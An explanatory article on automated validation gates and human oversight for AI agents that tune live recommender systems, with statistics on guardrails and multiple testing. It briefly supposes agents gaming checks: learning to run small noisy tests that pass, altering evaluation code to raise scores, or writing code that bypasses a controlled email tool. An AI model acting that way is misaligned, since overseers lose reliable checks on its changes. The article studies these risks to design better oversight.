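# Human oversight of autonomous optimisation agents in production: what automated validation gates can and cannot guarantee

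## How optimisation agents change live systems, and where the checks sit

An optimisation agent is an AI system that proposes, tests and sometimes deploys changes to a live system to improve chosen measures. The best-described ones work on recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or adverts each user gets and in what order. The settings, code or rules that an agent may alter are called the configuration. A large recommender has a lot to configure, including how much a click counts against a minute of watching, how fast the underlying model learns, and which users get which version of the feed. Tuning these by hand is slow. Meta (2026), which built an agent for its advertising models, says one full cycle of guessing, training, testing and analysing takes days to weeks. The newer agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read past results,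 suggest the next change and write the code for it.

Most of the changes an agent suggests are not useful, and some are harmful. Validation gates are automated checks that a proposed change must pass before it moves to each next stage and eventually reaches all users.

### The stages of a change

Companies use different names for the stages, but a change follows much the same path everywhere, starting with a proposal. The agent in *AgenticRecTune* (2026) picks parameter values, writes the files that contain them and schedules an experiment on the company's testing platform. The experiment starts after a user's review. *CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that picks a complete configuration every cycle and a numerical optimiser that makes each choice fit a fixed budget.

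The company next tests the altered model offline by training it on past logs and measuring how well it predicts what users went on to do. Users notice nothing, and the test is easy to repeat hundreds of times. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed offline evaluations on two feeds of a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. It lists nine launch reviews for the same feeds, the step at which NetEase decides whether to release a change to all users.

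A candidate that does well offline can go on to an online A/B test, in which some live users get the new configuration while a comparable group keeps the old one. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the Chinese video company Kuaishou in which each round received 10% of real traffic and was compared with a control group of the same size.

If the test goes well, the company releases the new configuration to more users in steps. *SQR* (2018), a paper from LinkedIn, describes starting with a small percentage of users, waiting to see whether the metrics look good, then raising the percentage and waiting again. On average, LinkedIn waited 6 days at 5% and 6.5 days at 50%. After full release, the new configuration becomes the baseline that the next candidate has to beat.

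| Stage | What happens | Typical check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent writes a new configuration | The change stays within permitted settings or code |
| Offline test | The company scores it on recorded data | The score rises and no protected measure falls too far |
| Online A/B test | A random share of live users gets it | The gain is larger than chance would explain |
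| Staged release | The share grows in steps | Live measures hold up at each step |
| Full release | Everyone gets it | Monitoring carries on |

The order of the checks varies. AgentX, another Kuaishou system, runs a canary release before the A/B test has produced a result. A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic first and halts the rollout if metrics worsen.

*AgentX* (2026) also gives the most complete count of how many ideas pass each stage. The system produced 374 ideas over three weeks. Of these, 106 passed the first review, 100 reached a live test, and 10 did well enough there to qualify for full release. Most of the ideas rejected early may have been sound, since in 64.7% of rejections another experiment already held the setting that the agent wanted to change. The 90 that reached a live test but didn't qualify for release worked as code but didn't do well enough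 with users.

A separate Kuaishou study of new model designs found a similar drop between offline and online results. Of 180 completed runs, 104 beat the baseline on public datasets. Kuaishou took 22 candidates to live A/B tests, and 5 had positive results. The offline hurdle was low because the baseline was a simplified version of the production model. Still, a good offline score seems more useful for choosing what to test live than for predicting the result.

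### Reading an A/B test

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns who gets a change. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains that random assignment balances everything else that might affect the result, so any difference between the groups must come from either the change or noise.

Suppose a video service gives a new ranking rule to 10,000 randomly chosen users and leaves 10,000 others on the old one. A month later, 41.5% of the first group are still active, against 40.0% of the second, so the estimated effect is +1.5 percentage points. A rerun with 20,000 different users would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error, here about 0.7 points, measures how much such estimates typically vary. Extending 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.9 points. If the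 experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Calling the result "statistically significant" at the usual level means only that the interval excludes zero.

Changes to a mature system tend to have tiny effects, which are hard to detect because halving the standard error takes four times as many users. If the new rule really added a tenth of a point, the service would need about 1.8 million users in each group to have even a 50% chance of a significant result.

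An outcome metric is a slow measure of what the organisation wants, such as whether people are still active after a month. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), a paper from Netflix, calls this a "north star" and notes that the vast majority of changes to a subscription service move retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. Experimenters therefore turn to a proxy metric, a measure that stands in for the outcome and is quick and easy to collect. Chou's example is engagement. In the small experiment above, the proxy might be minutes watched in the first week, which respond sooner and more strongly to a change in ranking. The service has to find out separately whether more minutes in week one mean more users in week five.

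### YouTube's two loops

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube's agents divide their work between a fast loop that works on proxies and a slow loop that works on outcomes.

An offline agent runs the fast loop. Every five minutes, it proposes changes, starts training jobs on the latest day's data or scores the results. Its proposals are about the size of an engineer's, some ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand. It scores changes to the learning algorithm or the network's structure by the model's prediction error, which is comparable across candidates because they all predict the same thing. Changes to the reward, the formula that defines a good recommendation, are harder to score because they change what the model has to predict. A model that has to predict only clicks will show a smaller error than one that has to predict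 clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The agent therefore scores reward changes with a separate proxy, such as how closely the model's predictions track whether people watch for a long time.

A second agent runs the slow loop once a day. It ranks the whole pool of candidates, starts live experiments for the top few, ends the experiments of candidates that are no longer among them, and writes the live results into a journal that both agents read. Training a model takes hours, but gathering evidence about user satisfaction takes days or weeks. Engineers supply the research idea at the start and review the metrics at the end.

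Wang and colleagues give order-of-magnitude figures for throughput of about 100 experiments a week, against 1 to 10 for engineers working by hand. They do not say how many of the 100 are offline trials and how many are live tests, so the figure does not mean that users see 100 new versions of YouTube every week. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' hand-made launches on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the metric for the relevant part of the site. The gains are still very small. For example, a switch of learning algorithm raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.06%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.09%.

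The speed at which agents propose changes matters for the gates as well as for the engineers. If a gate wrongly passes one in forty worthless changes, it will pass about one every two months when agents propose five worthless changes a week, and two or three a week when they propose a hundred.

### GEARS: from hundreds of candidates to one

*Decoding ML Decision* (Yun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the trace of a complete session of GEARS, a system that Meta uses to tune rankings on nine of its product surfaces. The metrics are anonymous, but the trace gives the numbers at each gate, which makes GEARS a good system to examine in detail.

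GEARS looks for policies, which are configurations that assign a treatment to each group of users. Policies are useful because giving everyone the same treatment often improves one metric but worsens another. In an experiment that Yun and colleagues use as a case study, one treatment raised Metric 2 by 0.282% and lowered Metric 1 by 0.049%, while a second raised Metric 1 by 0.036% and lowered Metric 2 by 0.289%. Very active users did better with the first treatment, and less active users did better with the second. The top policy that GEARS found by dividing users into groups had an estimated gain of 0.350% on Metric 2 and no clear change in Metric 1.

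The published session covers a different request, to keep the gain in Metric 1 while neutralising a loss in Metric 2. GEARS handles such requests in three stages.

The first stage generates candidate policies and discards most of them. It starts from an experiment that has already run, in this case on a billion users. A statistical routine, rather than a language model, sorts users into groups by some feature of their behaviour, estimates the effect of each treatment in each group, and assembles hundreds of candidates. A filter then drops any policy if another beats it on at least one metric by more than a set multiple of the standard error and does not lose to it by more than that margin on any other metric. This left 29 policies. The language model then turned the request into a short program that screened these for harm to Metric 2, the guardrail metric (a measure that the agent is not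 trying to improve but must not harm beyond a set limit), and 16 passed.

In the second stage, the language model gathers background on the leading policy. It looked up the feature that defined the policy's user groups, a count of each user's engagement over two days. It also retrieved the cohort shift ratio, which is the share of users who change groups over six months. The ratio was 8%, below the limit of 15%. This stage can also produce a written rationale for human reviewers.

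The third stage applies two fixed checks without a language model. One compares the cohort shift ratio with its limit, and the other requires the 95% confidence interval for the main metric to exclude zero. The policy changed Metric 1 by +0.832% (95% interval +0.793% to +0.871%) and Metric 2 by -0.026% (-0.060% to +0.008%). The Metric 1 interval excludes zero, while the Metric 2 interval includes it, so GEARS classes the effect on Metric 2 as neutral. GEARS promoted this one policy to its list of recommendations, a step before switching it on for users. The policy avoided the harm that a naive baseline did to Metric 2, but kept 76% of that baseline's Metric 1 gain.

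The guardrail filter applied in the session is less strict than the one Yun and colleagues use as their general example. The general example keeps a policy only if the lower end of the interval for Metric 2 is at or above zero. In the session, only the upper end (the value plus the half-width) has to be at or above zero. The promoted policy meets that condition by 0.008 percentage points and would have failed the stricter one.

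A GEARS session costs about $3.75 in model fees, and the job now takes one or two days instead of the one or two weeks engineers used to need. GEARS works entirely offline, and the figures for the winning candidate come from the same past experiment as those for the hundreds it beat.

### Brittle, overfitted, guaranteed

An agent can produce a bad configuration without any bad intent, by optimising for the data it has. A brittle configuration works under the test conditions but fails when they change. Yun and colleagues describe the typical case, in which a group of users responds strongly to a treatment but the feature that defines the group drifts. For example, a policy might give more live video to people who watched a lot of sport in the past two days, and the test might run during a World Cup. The gain in July would be real, but by September the same rule would select different people.

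An overfitted configuration's measured gain was never real, because the configuration fits noise in the test data. Suppose an agent tries 200 changes that have no effect, each in an experiment the size of the one with 20,000 users. The best of the 200 will typically show a gain of about 1.9 points, more than the 1.5 points in the original example. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent can also overfit by repeatedly choosing new ideas after looking at scores on the same held-out data. A second test on fresh users the next day would probably expose the overfitted change, but the brittle one would pass.

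No gate can promise a good configuration outright, so "guarantee" here means a statement that holds if named assumptions hold. The 95% attached to a confidence interval is a guarantee of this kind. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes how often intervals from many valid applications contain the true value, and is not a property of any single interval. Valid application is a demanding condition because it covers how the experimenters assigned users and collected the data, and also whether they chose to present a result because it looked good.

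That last assumption is a problem for a system designed to pick the policy that looks best. Yun and colleagues correctly describe the final checks in GEARS as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. But determinism is a property of the code and doesn't show whether the assumptions behind the interval hold for the data.

Three questions apply to every gate. Which data does it use, from when, and how many times had the data already been examined? What does a pass establish, and under which assumptions? Which bad changes still get through?

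## Guardrails: limits on what may change and what may get worse

Guardrails can limit an agent's actions or the effects of its changes. An action limit restricts the agent to, for example, certain files or a range of values. A metric limit restricts how much a metric may worsen, for example by requiring that viewing time not fall by more than a set amount. Software can enforce an action limit before anyone runs a test, but a metric limit needs data, so it is only as reliable as the measurement.

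### Limits on what the agent can alter

AutoLR, NetEase's agent, edits code, so its action limits apply to files. Every proposal must name the parts of the code it will change. Before training starts, a read-only check confirms that those parts exist, that the necessary data is available, and that the proposal leaves the evaluation code alone. Zhang and colleagues freeze the evaluation code for the whole session. Otherwise, an agent trying to fix the handling of missing watch times could inadvertently raise the score without improving any recommendations.

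Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Steer*, describe limits on numbers. Their agent, Sortify, tunes product rankings for the online marketplace Shopee and publishes new settings about every four hours. Its language model does not choose the ranking weights. A numerical search tries 5,000 combinations of seven weights each round and picks the best-scoring one, and the language model adjusts two inputs to that search:

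- **The forecast.** Sortify predicts a change's live effect from its offline effect with a straight line: live effect = slope × offline effect + intercept. If recent forecasts were too optimistic, the model can lower the intercept, by at most 0.1 per round.
- **The penalty for breaking a constraint.** A candidate that exceeds a constraint by *v* loses λ × *v*² points, where λ is the penalty weight. The model can multiply λ by anything from 0.5 to 2.

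The prompt states both ranges, and the code enforces them. If the model returns an intercept change of 0.4, the code reduces it to the limit, 0.1. The code also rejects adjustments to forecasts that don't exist and treats a missing value as "no change". If the model times out or returns something unreadable, the code makes no adjustment.

Limiting the change in each round does not limit the total change, so Sortify also keeps penalty weights between a floor and a ceiling, for example 1,000 and 80,000. Without a ceiling, a weight of 20,000 that doubled every round would pass a million within a day. Cheng and colleagues chose these limits by comparing penalties with the 0.5 to 2 points that a good candidate typically earns. At a weight of 1,000, exceeding a constraint by 1% deducts 0.1 points, which is barely a deterrent. At 80,000 it deducts 8 points, and the search would avoid anything near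 the constraint. Their list of safety layers has no such limit for the intercept, which could in principle move by 0.6 in a day. However, a separate statistical update keeps pulling the forecast towards observed results.

Sortify's limits bound what the language model can feed into the search in one round. This supports a narrower claim than the one Cheng and colleagues make, that the model "cannot destabilize the system even under adversarial or degenerate outputs". The ranking can still change within these limits. In a 25-hour experiment, the weight on orders from adverts ranged from 1.96 to 8.91. Even when the system falls back to no adjustment, the search still runs and publishes new weights, so the ranking users see can still change.

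### A limit in a prompt and a limit in code

Sortify's ranges appear in both places, but only the code enforces them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) illustrates the difference with email. An agent told never to email customer data without approval will usually comply, but it may misread or ignore the instruction. An agent without permission to send email can't send any.

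Suppose a model breaks a limit written in its instructions once in a thousand proposals. At 100 proposals a week, that makes about five breaches a year, and the rate could change with the next version of the model. A clamp allows none, provided its code is correct and every change goes through it, and nobody has to estimate how reliably the model follows instructions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code might write a helper function that sends email directly, bypassing the controlled tool. The safest place for a limit is therefore outside the agent, in the service that applies the settings.

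YouTube's published prompt for the agent that ranks candidates for live experiments includes a written guardrail, "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". Engineers then review the live metrics. Wang and colleagues don't describe any code that enforces the limit, though YouTube may well have some. Their mathematical statement of the problem includes a constraint on things like training cost, but they don't explain how the system applies it.

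The instruction also doesn't specify whether the 1% applies to the estimate or to one end of its confidence interval. Some candidates have never been live, so the model can only predict their effect on Metric 3.

### Limits on what may get worse

AutoLR's metric limit is a short formula. A candidate passes only if, for every protected metric *k*,

*q*ₖ × (new value − current value) ≥ −εₖ

Here *q*ₖ is +1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better, and εₖ is the allowed regression, the largest acceptable loss on that metric. Suppose a prediction error rises from 0.300 to 0.304 and the allowed regression is 0.003. The left side is −0.004, which is below −0.003, so the candidate fails however much its main score improves. In the surviving records from one of NetEase's two feeds, this rule blocked some candidates whose main score was high enough for promotion.

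Zhang and colleagues do not count missing data as compliance. Doing so is an easy mistake, because a program that searches a results file for violations will find none in an empty file. Sortify can safely fill in a missing action with "no change" because this leaves the settings alone, but filling in missing results with "no harm" would be a guess about the effect on users.

The formula compares single numbers, each from one training run, and makes no allowance for noise. If two identical runs can differ by more than εₖ, the formula will reject some harmless candidates and pass some harmful ones. A live A/B test gives a confidence interval, and the company must decide which part of the interval to use in the comparison.

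### Three rules for one interval

The policy GEARS promoted changed its guardrail metric by −0.026%, with an interval from −0.060% to +0.008%. Three common rules lead to different decisions on this result.

| Rule | Condition for passing | GEARS result | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound rule | Lower end is at or above zero | Fails | The metric did not fall |
| Upper-bound rule | Upper end is at or above zero | Passes | The test did not show a fall |
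| Non-inferiority | Lower end is at or above minus the margin | Passes if the margin is at least 0.060% | The metric fell by no more than the margin |

The GEARS session used the upper-bound rule, which is less strict than the lower-bound rule. Yun and colleagues do not declare a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that a company decides before the test to accept. The policy would have passed with a margin of 0.10% but failed with one of 0.05%, so anyone who picked the margin after seeing the result could choose whether the policy passed.

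These figures treat ± as the half-width of the interval, which fits the session's description, but Yun and colleagues label ± as a standard error in another table. If it is a standard error here too, the interval would run from about −0.093% to +0.041%. The lower-bound and upper-bound rules would give the same verdicts, and non-inferiority would need a margin of 0.093%.

The lower-bound rule is too strict for most guardrails. If a change has no effect on a metric, the lower end of a 95% interval will reach zero only 2.5% of the time, however many users are in the test, so the rule would reject 39 out of 40 such changes.

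The upper-bound rule has the opposite flaw, because noisier results pass more easily. Suppose Meta had found the same −0.026% with four times as many users. The interval would have been half as wide, from −0.043% to −0.009%, and the policy would have failed. With a quarter of the users, the interval would have run from −0.094% to +0.042%, and the policy would have passed easily.

The next table shows how often two changes would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05%. One truly lowers the metric by 0.05%, and the other has no effect.

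| Users, relative to the GEARS test | Harmful change, upper-bound rule | Harmful change, non-inferiority | Harmless change, upper-bound rule | Harmless change, non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 89% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 11% |
| One quarter | 70% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 30% |
| The same | 18% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 82% |
| Four times | Under 0.1% | 2.5% | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

A small test lets most harmful changes through under the upper-bound rule, but blocks most harmless ones under non-inferiority. Non-inferiority therefore gives anyone who wants a change approved a reason to collect more data. This seems especially important for an agent that learns from past approvals, because under the upper-bound rule it could learn to run small, noisy tests, which tend to pass.

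### Using a margin in practice

Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for its guardrails. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give the example of a change meant to increase music listening, with podcast minutes as the guardrail in case people merely switch from podcasts to music. Spotify also runs a deterioration test on both metrics to look for evidence that either got worse. This is the same upper-bound rule, used in addition to the margin rather than in place of it.

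A change can pass the non-inferiority test but fail the deterioration test. With a margin of 0.05%, a result of −0.03% ± 0.01% passes the first because the loss is at most 0.04%, but fails the second because the loss is almost certainly real. Someone then has to decide whether the gain is worth a real but tolerable loss.

If a change must pass every guardrail, adding guardrails does not require a stricter significance level. Extra tests on other metrics can't make it easier for a change that does unacceptable harm to podcast minutes to pass the podcast test. They do make good changes less likely to pass overall. If each of ten independent guardrails passes a harmless change 80% of the time, only 11% of harmless changes will pass all ten. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct the power of each test, which is its chance of passing a change that deserves to pass. To keep the overall chance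 at 80% or more, each of the ten tests needs a power of 98%, which takes about twice as many users.

According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), Airbnb sends a change to the affected teams for review if the estimated loss on a metric exceeds a threshold, or if the standard error exceeds a set fraction of that threshold, such as 0.8. For sensitive metrics such as revenue, it can also flag any statistically significant fall. The cap on the standard error stops the noisiest tests from passing without review, but 0.8 is generous. With a standard error at that limit, a change whose true loss is twice the threshold would still pass the check on estimated loss about one time in ten. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stopped about five of them.

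*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies non-inferiority to changes that agents make to themselves. The proposal fixes the margins before the test, and a high score cannot override hard limits such as tool permissions. If the result is inconclusive, the current version stays. Lonkar recommends logging "inconclusive" separately from "harmful", which makes sense because an inconclusive change, unlike a harmful one, may deserve a larger test. Lonkar has tried the scheme only in a simulation, not on a working agent.

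Someone has to set the margin by deciding how much podcast listening is worth giving up for more music, because statistics cannot determine this. Yun and colleagues report one live gain of 0.011%, so a possible loss of 0.060% is not obviously negligible, although the metrics are anonymous and may not be comparable. They also call three policies from another experiment "neutral" on one metric, but the intervals reach down to between −0.082% and −0.089%, so "not shown to be harmful" would be more accurate.

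### Harm within the limits

A correctly enforced action limit guarantees that the listed settings stay within their ranges. A non-inferiority test gives a weaker guarantee, with a known error rate, that a listed metric fell by no more than its allowed margin among the users tested. The margin applies to each change separately, so small permitted losses can add up over many changes. Neither limit covers settings or metrics that nobody listed.

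A measure with no guardrail can get worse, as Sortify shows. Its constraints covered orders and several measures of advertising, but not Advertiser Value, which measures advertisers' return on their spending. Advertiser Value was below the control group's level in five of the six rounds that Cheng and colleagues report, by as much as 10.8%. Sortify also tried to protect advertising revenue indirectly, by limiting how much influence expected advertising income could lose in the ranking, but revenue was still below control in four of the six rounds. Some of these falls may be noise, because each round covered only a few hours of traffic and the results are reported without uncertainty intervals. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless regard the pressure on advertisers as persistent.

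Permitted changes can also be harmful in combination. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a database and may send email. Either action is fine alone, but together they can leak confidential data. Similarly, one change to a feed might let the same creator appear more often, while another gives more weight to a user's latest click. Each might pass its own test, but together they could fill the screen with one celebrity after a single click. Limits on each setting would not prevent this. Sortify partly guards against such combinations by freezing the penalty weights for a round after a large correction to the forecasts. The freeze is meant to make the next result easier to interpret, but it also prevents two large adjustments from happening at once.

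Averages can hide harm to a small group. Suppose everyone watches the same amount of video, and a change makes 5% of users watch 1% less and the rest watch 0.05% more. The average falls by only 0.0025%, which almost any guardrail would pass. Policies like those from GEARS need particular care because they deliberately treat groups differently.

A company can set a guardrail for each group, but smaller groups give noisier results. In a test as precise as the GEARS one, the interval for 5% of users would be about 4.5 times as wide, or ±0.15%. That is narrow enough to catch the 1% loss, but a 0.1% loss in the same group would pass the upper-bound rule about three times in four.

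## Significance tests when the agent picks the best of many candidates

GEARS promotes a policy only if the 95% confidence interval for its main metric excludes zero. If engineers had fixed one policy before the experiment and it had no effect, the interval would still lie wholly above zero 2.5% of the time, and the gate would wrongly pass the policy.

But GEARS builds hundreds of policies from one experiment, then tests the top scorer on the same data used to select it. A policy can score highest because it works, because the users who happened to get it were unusually active, or both. Repeating the calculation on the same users can't separate these causes. Yun and colleagues don't describe a correction for the number of candidates or a second test on new users before promotion. They do report a one-month backtest of another policy, but that tests whether a gain lasts.

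### Two hundred useless changes

If an agent tries 200 useless changes, with independent noise in each result, each change has a 2.5% chance of passing the gate, so about five pass on average. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The best of the 200 looks about 2.75 standard errors better than it is, well above the 1.96 that the gate requires.

Policies from one experiment are not independent, though. Two policies that treat 90% of users the same way share most of the random variation in their results. The next table shows the results for the 200 useless changes if every pair has the same correlation.

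| Correlation | Average number of false passes | Chance of at least one | Average overstatement of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.4% | 2.75 standard errors |
| 0.5 | 5 | 49% | 1.9 standard errors |
| 0.9 | 5 | 13% | 0.9 standard errors |

The average stays at five false passes per search because each change still has a 2.5% chance, but correlation makes the false passes cluster. At a correlation of 0.9, seven searches in eight produce none, and the eighth produces about 40. Agreement between the leading candidates is therefore weak evidence that their gains are real. In the GEARS case study, the top three policies had estimated gains of 0.350%, 0.349% and 0.338% on Metric 2. They look like three versions of one policy, which also suggests that the hundreds of candidates amount to far fewer independent tries.

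Counting only finished policies leaves out the search within each policy, where the agent chooses a treatment for each group of users. If there are two treatments that have no effect, a control group of the same size as each treatment group, and four equal groups of users, choosing whichever treatment looks better in each group adds about 0.8 standard errors to the policy's estimated gain before anyone compares it with another policy.

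None of this casts doubt on the policy that GEARS promoted in the published session. Its gain of 0.832% ± 0.039% is about 42 standard errors from zero if the ± is a 95% interval, or 21 if it is a standard error. On the first reading, subtracting 2.75 standard errors still leaves a gain of about 0.78%.

A small lift can pass a significance test for a single treatment but fail once the test accounts for picking the best of several. One treatment in the case study raised Metric 1 by 0.036% ± 0.034%, which is 2.1 standard errors if the ± is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. That is enough for a single treatment named in advance, but the better of two would need about 2.2. Yun and colleagues also list 14 lifts from live deployments, ranging from 0.011% to 0.37%, without intervals. If those tests were as precise as the case study's, three of the lifts would miss the threshold for a single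 treatment, and six would miss a threshold adjusted for 200 candidates. Yun and colleagues don't say whether Meta measured the lifts on fresh users after choosing the policies. If it did, the search did not inflate them.

### How many passes are false

With a 2.5% false-pass rate, much more than 2.5% of passes can be false. Suppose 1,000 ideas are each tested once, and 100 of them work. With 80% power, 80 of the good ideas pass. Of the 900 that don't work, 22 or 23 (2.5%) also pass, so about 22% of all passes are false.

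Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call this share the false-positive risk. If *u* is the share of ideas that don't work,

false-positive risk = 0.025 × *u* / (0.025 × *u* + power × (1 − *u*))

They apply the formula to published success rates from several organisations.

| Organisation | Ideas that work | Risk at 80% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 20% power |
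|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Netflix, Booking.com, Google Ads | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |

The success rates are rough estimates, because organisations count successes differently and nobody knows the true figures. *False Positives in A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Chen, 2024) estimates the true rate from the share of tests that show a significant gain. The same method gives a rough figure for AgentX, the Kuaishou system in which 10 of 100 live tests qualified for release. If a significant gain had been the only requirement and the tests had 80% power, these results would imply that a little under 10% of the ideas worked and that about two of the ten that qualified were false positives.

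These calculations assume one test per idea. Kohavi and colleagues note that extra variants, repeated attempts at an idea and flexible data processing all raise the risk. An optimisation agent often does all three, so the table probably understates the risk for agents unless they propose much better ideas than people do.

When a released change does nothing, the company still has to maintain the extra code, and an agent that reads its own records will treat the false success as a reason to try similar changes. Slightly harmful changes can also pass the test. If each of 200 independent changes lowers the metric by half a standard error, the chance that at least one passes as an improvement is about 75%.

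### The winner's curse

Even when the winning candidate works, it usually works less well than it appears to. Researchers call this the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two versions of it and connects both to regret, the loss from choosing the wrong treatment.

Suppose treatment A truly adds 1.0% to sales and treatment B adds 0.8%, but a test shows 0.9% for A and 1.3% for B. The company releases B. Its estimate is 0.5 percentage points above B's true effect (the selective winner's curse) and 0.3 points above the true effect of A, the best treatment (the global winner's curse). The difference between these two gaps, 0.2 points, is the regret.

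A company that cares only about regret can pick the candidate with the highest estimate and ignore the estimate's size. The size matters when the company has to decide whether there is any gain, or whether the gain justifies the cost of switching. Removing bias from an estimate usually makes it noisier, and Berman and colleagues warn that a corrected estimate may be too noisy to show whether the winner beats the current version. In their simulations, no method was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimate did well when the treatments differed a lot, but cross-fitting was better at removing bias when they were similar. Cross-fitting chooses the winner on one part of the data, measures it on the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

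A significance threshold creates a winner's curse even with one candidate, because results inflated by chance are more likely to pass. On average, the results that pass overstate the true effect by about 12% at 80% power and by more than 100% at 20% power.

Tests of rounded buttons show how large the exaggeration can get. An earlier study of 919 website visits found that rounding the corners of page elements raised clicks by 55%. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same idea on three other websites, with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each. The lifts were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The original test had only a 3% chance of detecting a true 2% gain, so almost any significant result had to be a large overestimate. Differences between the websites could explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor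 of about a hundred.

The A/B Agent tests at Kuaishou are a less extreme case. The agent tried five strategies over eight days, and the last was the best, with a 4.829% gain in sales (95% interval 2.38% to 7.27%). This gain is 3.9 standard errors from zero, so it remains clearly significant after correcting for five tries. But if all five strategies had the same true effect, the highest measured gain would overstate it by roughly 1.5 percentage points on average.

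Jiang and colleagues also report that the agent's strategy beat an expert's by 2.15 percentage points, but they give no interval for the difference. The expert's interval ran from −0.22% to 5.58%. If the two results are independent, the interval for the difference is about −1.6 to +5.9 points, so the agent's strategy may not be better than the expert's.

### Raising the threshold

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-pass rate by the number of candidates. For 200 candidates, a rate of 2.5% becomes 0.0125% per candidate, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3.66 standard errors. The chance of even one false pass is then at most 2.5%, no matter how the candidates are correlated.

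The stricter threshold also rejects more real improvements. A change that had an 80% chance of passing at a threshold of 1.96 has about a 19% chance at 3.66, and restoring the 80% chance takes 2.6 times as many users. The correction has to count every candidate the search considered. Dividing the significance level by the 16 policies that survived the GEARS guardrail filter would give a threshold of 2.96 and ignore the hundreds already discarded using the same results.

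A company can accept a few false passes in exchange for finding more real improvements. The false discovery rate is the expected share of passes that are false. It is usually controlled with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the candidates by p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the change did nothing. With 200 candidates and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, the procedure compares the *k*th-smallest p-value with a threshold of *k*/200 × 10%. It finds the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below the threshold and passes the top *k* candidates. The threshold becomes more lenient when there are more good candidates.

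The next table compares the options for 200 independent candidates. Of these, 20 are real improvements, each with an 80% chance of passing an ordinary test.

| Rule | Threshold in standard errors | Real improvements passed, out of 20 | False passes, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 16 | 4.5 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | About 2.5 | 13 | About 1 |
| Bonferroni | 3.66 | 4 | 0.02 |
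| No correction, then a second test of equal size on fresh users | 1.96 both times | 13 | 0.1 |

The false discovery rate describes the whole list of passes. If an agent releases only the changes with the largest lifts, and these come from the noisiest tests, a larger share of the released changes could be false positives. The standard procedure also assumes that the results are independent or positively correlated in a particular way.

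Some corrections for multiple tests need a complete batch of results, but an agent produces candidates week after week. Javanmard and Montanari (2018) developed rules for testing candidates as they arrive. Each new test gets its own significance level, which becomes more lenient after a discovery and stricter during a long run of failures. A good idea that arrives after a bad month therefore faces a stricter test. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the tests are related, which are harder to defend when earlier results on the same users shape later candidates.

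Engineers can avoid guessing how many independent tries a search contains by shuffling the records of which users received which treatment and rerunning the entire search. Repeating this many times shows how good the winning candidate typically looks when no treatment has a real effect. The method accounts for both the correlation between policies and the choices made within each policy.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents that analyse data. Because an agent is a program, researchers can reset it and replay it on resampled data, see whether its choice of analysis depends on the results, and correct the p-value. This requires running the agent many times. At $3.75 in model fees per session, 1,000 replays of GEARS would cost $3,750, which is trivial compared with the cost of a bad release but more than twice the system's annual model budget.

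### Shrinking the winner's estimate

Shrinkage leaves the candidates alone and reduces the estimated gain. It uses past experiments to judge how large true effects tend to be. In its simplest form,

shrunken estimate = estimate × *v* / (*v* + *s*²)

where *s* is the test's standard error and *v* is the variance of true effects across experiments. If true effects typically vary by 0.05% around zero and the standard error is also 0.05%, the formula halves every estimate. A lift of 0.15% becomes 0.075%.

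*Overcoming the winner's curse* (Kessler, 2024) proposed this kind of shrinkage at Amazon, where uncorrected estimates can overstate what a product group has achieved and lead the company to give it too many resources. But using the same *v* for every experiment can shrink a rare big success too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) lets *v* grow with the estimate. With the same typical variation of 0.05%, the promoted GEARS policy's 0.832% would fall to 0.72% under uniform shrinkage but only to 0.830% under the hybrid version. The 0.15% lift would become 0.107%.

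Mudd and colleagues checked the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average gap between the first estimate and the repeat was 21% smaller with hybrid shrinkage than with no correction, and 12% smaller with uniform shrinkage. This is good evidence that shrinkage helps, but most of the gap remained. Some of the remaining gap is noise in the repeats, which no method could remove.

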